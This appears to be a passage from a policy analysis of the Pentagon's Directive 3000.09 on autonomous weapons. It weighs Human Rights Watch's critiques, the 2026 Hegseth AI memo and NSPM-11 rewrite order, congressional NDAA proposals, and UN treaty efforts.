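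### The improvements that Human Rights Watch credited

The HRW review welcomed the new geographic limit. Like the older time limit, it depends on what commanders and operators intend. The 2023 directive adds other environmental and operational limits. According to Scharre, the department therefore cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography".

Human Rights Watch understated this improvement by describing it only as a check before formal development. The same limit appears in the directive's general policy, so it also applies to weapons exempt from senior review. But the directive sets no maximum area or duration, so a weapon that searches a whole province for a week is within the directive's limits if the commander intends it to.

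Human Rights Watch also noted that the directive now includes the department's five ethical principles for artificial intelligence, which require the technology to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Scharre pointed out that it had previously been unclear how the principles related to the directive. A related addition requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand and audit. Scharre connected this requirement with deep learning, a method whose results are often hard to explain.

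The "governable" principle comes closest to what Human Rights Watch means by control. It requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. But it applies only to artificial intelligence, so it would not cover an older autonomous weapon that follows fixed rules instead.

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials acknowledged that projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines for artificial intelligence. The projects surveyed included weapons for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage.

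### Did a 2026 memo remove the judgment standard?

In March 2026, Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* that a January memo on artificial intelligence had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The article was mainly about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let the department use its products for fully autonomous weapons.

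The memo is an artificial intelligence strategy (Department of War, 2026) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The six-page memo does not mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgment, and it neither sets nor cancels any rule on what an operator of an autonomous weapon must be able to do.

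Human Rights Watch still had good reason to find the memo alarming. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered the department to use AI models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses, and to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. These orders remove limits that companies like Anthropic might impose but leave the department's own limits in place.

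Two other orders in the memo could affect the directive later:

- The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements". The directive is not a statute, and the memo lists testing among the possible obstacles to speed. Read broadly, the board could waive parts of the directive without the urgent military need that the directive's own waiver requires. The memo does not show whether Hegseth intended this.
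- The department's chief AI office must bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. This threatens the ethical principles more directly than the judgment standard, which applies to a weapon whether or not it uses artificial intelligence.

The memo also has a classified annex, so the public text cannot settle the matter completely.

A memo from the Secretary could in principle displace the directive, since the Secretary outranks the Deputy Secretary who approved it and no statute yet protects the judgment standard. But an order dropping such a well-known rule would probably name the rule or at least contradict it. The public memo does neither, so it is weak evidence that the rule has been removed.

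Later documents describe the directive as still in force. President Trump ordered an update to it in June 2026, which would have been odd if the memo had already replaced it. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth about any revision that "curtails the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement". Gallego (2026) described the directive as the Pentagon's core policy on these weapons since January 2023. Human Rights Watch was therefore probably wrong, although it hedged its claim with "apparently".

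The ordered update threatens the standard more than the memo does. The White House order does not mention human judgment. It requires the new edition to respect the chain of command and fit a policy that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is close to the physical side of control that Human Rights Watch wanted in 2023. The next edition could therefore bring back the idea of control but still drop the judgment standard.

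## National law and a treaty as the alternative

Better drafting would not have satisfied the directive's critics, because they want rules that the Pentagon cannot rewrite by itself. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic ask states to put three elements into law:

1. a ban on weapons that "by their nature" select and engage targets without meaningful human control;
2. a ban on autonomous weapons that target people;
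3. duties to ensure that people use all other autonomous weapons only with meaningful human control.

Both bans would cover development and production as well as use. Human Rights Watch wrote the elements for a treaty but considers them equally suitable for national law. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, recommended a similar combination in 2021.

### The directive measured against the three elements

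The directive does not ban autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control or those that target people. It lets officials approve any kind of autonomous weapon, and the Deputy Secretary can waive senior review in an emergency. Human Rights Watch also points to the directive's 2023 definition of failure, under which minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". It responds that this might be the right answer for such weapons.

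The contrast is real, but the sentence is weaker evidence than Human Rights Watch suggests. It is guidance for engineers on how to balance reliability against usefulness in a weapon the department has already decided to build. Any weapon that fires could hit the wrong target, so a country that had banned the people hunter from the earlier example would still need similar guidance for its tank hunter.

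The directive also rules out more than Human Rights Watch acknowledges. Its general design rules, which a waiver does not lift, would bar a weapon that roamed without limits on time or area and could neither stop nor request instructions. Such a weapon is probably the clearest example of one that inherently lacks human control.

The phrase "by their nature" is unclear in harder cases. The tank hunter could lack meaningful control by nature, or only when a commander sends it into a valley with a busy road. If it depends on the commander, the first ban does not apply, and any limits must come from the duties in the third element. The Red Cross committee tried to be more definite by proposing a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

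The gap is widest on the second element. Human Rights Watch observes that the directive distinguishes people from equipment mainly to loosen the rules for weapons that attack equipment. Autonomous weapons that target people remain available to any military service that can get them approved.

One argument for the second ban, on targeting people, is that it is illegal to attack soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and software would have to recognize them from their behavior. An opponent could answer that machines would still kill people when they attacked crewed tanks. Sensors might also one day make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers do. But the ban has a practical advantage over the other two elements, because it is much easier to determine whether a weapon targets people than whether control over it is meaningful.

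The directive comes closest to the third element in its limits on time and area and its rules on testing and training. Human Rights Watch accepts that such requirements, properly applied, could help secure "some level of human involvement". However, the directive requires human judgment rather than the control Human Rights Watch wants, and it does not require that someone be able to stop an unsupervised weapon during an attack.

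### The case against new international law

The US government mainly argues that the law of war already covers these weapons. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. A weapon that cannot be used within those rules is already illegal. In 2023 the United States and six allies submitted draft articles in Geneva that applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons. US diplomats have also argued that autonomy could spare civilians by making attacks more precise, a benefit that would be lost under a broad ban.

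Supporters of a treaty can accept all these rules and still want a new one, because the general law does not specify how much a person must know, or be able to do, when a machine picks the target. In 1995 states banned blinding laser weapons in a protocol to the Convention on Conventional Weapons, although the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The United States later joined that protocol. This precedent counters the claim that a specific ban would be redundant, but it does not show that autonomous weapons need one.

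The United States has preferred voluntary commitments. In 2021 it proposed that the Geneva talks produce a "code of conduct", but the proposal "won little support", according to Human Rights Watch. On 16 February 2023, two days after the review came out, the State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It calls on states to have senior officials oversee the most consequential military uses, to test systems, and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Much of this resembles the directive.

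Human Rights Watch responded that Washington should define "appropriate", a word used in both the declaration and the directive, and start negotiating binding law. The request for a definition was fair. Against the call for binding law, the declaration's defenders could argue that it was faster than a treaty, since more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. But China and Russia were not among them, so it did no better than a treaty at restraining the countries that worry the Pentagon most. It was also easy to change. The February text called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the version that states endorsed that November left this out.

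The other main objection concerns those rivals. The Congressional Research Service reports that some defense leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, published by the White House, goes further, asserting that competitors already use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

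Cheating on a treaty would be hard to detect, because two drones could look identical and differ only in a software setting that decides whether an operator must approve the attack. Past treaties give both sides some evidence. China and Russia joined the ban on blinding lasers. But in 2025 five NATO members that border Russia gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia had never joined. Autonomous weapons are probably more like mines than blinding lasers, because a country that expects an invasion has an obvious use for them.

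This objection is stronger against a ban on all autonomous weapons than against the narrower package that Human Rights Watch proposes. The United States could give up autonomous weapons that hunt people and still keep its missile defenses. Whether that would put it at a disadvantage depends on how useful those weapons would be, which the objection does not address.

### The agencies that the directive leaves out

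Human Rights Watch also wants national law because the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons. The CIA, the police and border agencies would not need the approvals that the army needs for the same weapon.

President Trump's memorandum, known as NSPM-11, narrows this gap slightly. It covers the whole "national security enterprise", which includes the CIA, and requires the artificial intelligence these agencies adopt to be controllable. But it does not extend senior review to the CIA, and it does not cover local police or autonomous weapons that work without artificial intelligence. The White House text does not name the border agencies, which would be covered only if they use national security systems or "otherwise serve a national security role".

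A treaty might not close the gap either. The Convention on Conventional Weapons applies to armed conflict, so a new protocol to it would not stop a police force from using an armed robot domestically, though national law could.

The memorandum also shows how easily internal policy can be undone. Trump needed no vote in Congress to rescind President Biden's 2024 memorandum on artificial intelligence in national security and the "associated guidance". Biden's guidance had prohibited agencies from removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the new memorandum as reversing several oversight requirements from the Biden years.

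### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It orders yearly reviews of the directive and an update within 90 days. The deadline was 3 September, and the department still does not appear to have published a new edition.

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Defense Department to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive and to explain why it made the change (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026), but the public has no right to be told.

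Yearly reviews could keep the rules current. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated in six months. But a standard that officials reopen every year is easier to weaken gradually, and developers have less reason to treat it as settled.

Meanwhile, the department is expanding the forces that would use such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a memo of 30 November about a new headquarters meant to unite the military's scattered drone programs. The planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the legislation they want, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

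Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the rewrite a week after Trump ordered it. He argued that 90 days was too short to study how changes might endanger US troops, and that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. After such an incident, an ally might refuse to let US forces use its bases or airspace. An enemy could therefore have a reason to cause an incident by manipulating a weapon the military had fielded in a hurry.

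Gallego asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the department had assessed this danger, whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its autonomous warfare group had staff working on civilian harm. Answers were due by 26 June. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS interviewed Gallego about a week after the letter.

These arguments are mostly about US military power, unlike those of Human Rights Watch. Critics of the administration were also defending the 2023 directive as a safeguard, although Human Rights Watch had found it inadequate. Gallego praised the directive's "rigorous procedures" and wanted to protect it.

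A Pentagon official told NOTUS in reply that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require a human in the loop, and Colonel Pelini had made much the same mistake in 2021.

Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite, and told NOTUS that the military would want reliable weapons regardless. But he also saw a chance for Congress to "make a difference" by writing into law the human role in decisions about force.

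### What Congress may put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee has gone furthest, with a draft defense authorization act for fiscal 2027 that would, according to the committee's summary, put the department's review process for autonomous weapons into statute. The Deputy Secretary could then no longer abolish senior review by signing a new directive.

The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives it more content. According to Liang, weapons would have to:

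- allow operators to supervise them, and to intervene or end an operation;
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of how they selected targets.

The requirement to allow intervention could matter most, because it would apparently let someone call off the tank hunter when the bus drives into the valley. The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The text published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) requires "a means for human intervention" to deactivate systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. This requirement extends the department's "governable" principle from artificial intelligence to autonomy in general.

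Jamming makes such a rule difficult to satisfy. If an enemy cuts the radio link, the operator cannot call off an attack, and much of the military appeal of autonomy is that a weapon can keep operating without the link. A strict reading would exclude many of the weapons the Pentagon wants. A looser reading would require only that the operator could have intervened if the radio had worked.

The draft also contains prohibitions. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that it would essentially ban the use of artificial intelligence or autonomy to launch nuclear weapons, to monitor or target individuals in the United States, or to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The last ban looks like the first element that Human Rights Watch wants, but the department would still largely interpret the standard for itself.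 NOTUS found that the bill does not detail what the required judgment would look like in planning attacks.

The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, and Liang concludes that it largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. The published accounts give no sign of a ban on targeting people. The office that would have to test whether the weapons work against adaptive enemies also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

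Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft also does not directly address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still waive a review required by law. They suggest that Congress might keep some power to waive the rules, in case a rigid law became outdated, and demand an update whenever a waiver lasts longer than expected. They also propose that a detailed law expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to reconsider it.

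The House committee's draft is more modest. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. Those procedures would help assign blame after an unlawful attack, but the draft would let the Pentagon set most of the standard.

In July, three House members from both parties introduced a separate bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous weapon, except in missile defense. For five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against another kind of source. The word "or" weakens the main rule, because oversight could mean watching a weapon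 without approving its targets.

None of these proposals would create rules on autonomous weapons for the CIA, police or border agencies.

The Senate committee reported its bill on 15 June 2026, and Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) shows it on the full Senate's calendar. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists floor debate on the House version. Both chambers must agree on one text before the president can sign it, and they do not appear to have done so by early December. Congress often finishes the annual defense act in December. If it does not finish before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bills lapse and the next Congress must start again.

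### The United Nations

International support for a treaty has grown since the review. In 2023 Human Rights Watch claimed a "majority of states", but it counted more than 70 countries that considered new law necessary, urgent and achievable, which was short of a majority of the UN's members. By 2025 campaigners counted at least 129 countries that supported a binding treaty, about two-thirds of the members.

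Countries counted as supporting a treaty disagree about what it should ban. China, for instance, has supported a prohibition but defined the banned weapons very narrowly. One of its criteria is that the weapon cannot be switched off once it starts, and few armies would want such a weapon.

Votes at the UN look even more lopsided. The table shows the results in the General Assembly's First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament resolutions before the resolutions go to the full Assembly.

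| Year | For | Against | Abstained | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |

These votes were on steps short of a treaty. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, the next one set up consultations in New York, and the 2025 resolution urged states to finish the work in Geneva with a view to future negotiations. The United States could support the first two while opposing a treaty, so a vote in favor is weak evidence of a government's position on one. The change in the US vote is more informative. In 2025 the United States joined Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel in opposing a text that still did not commit anyone to a ban.

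The Geneva talks work by consensus, which lets a single country block a decision. States began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014. At the convention's 2021 review conference, supporters of a treaty failed to get a mandate to negotiate one. Two years later, the members gave their expert group the more cautious task of formulating "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. By 2025 the group's draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American term, "judgement", with the critics' term, "control". That September, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft.

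The group's mandate ran to the next review conference, scheduled for November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a treaty by the end of that year, but the group was only tasked with preparing elements for one. Because decisions required consensus, either the United States or Russia could prevent negotiations.

Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the Convention on Conventional Weapons and without the largest military powers, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would not bind the United States, but it could bind countries that US forces depend on. The Philippines, which gives those forces access to several bases, has supported a treaty. If it joined one that banned autonomous weapons that target people, it could refuse to have them on its soil.
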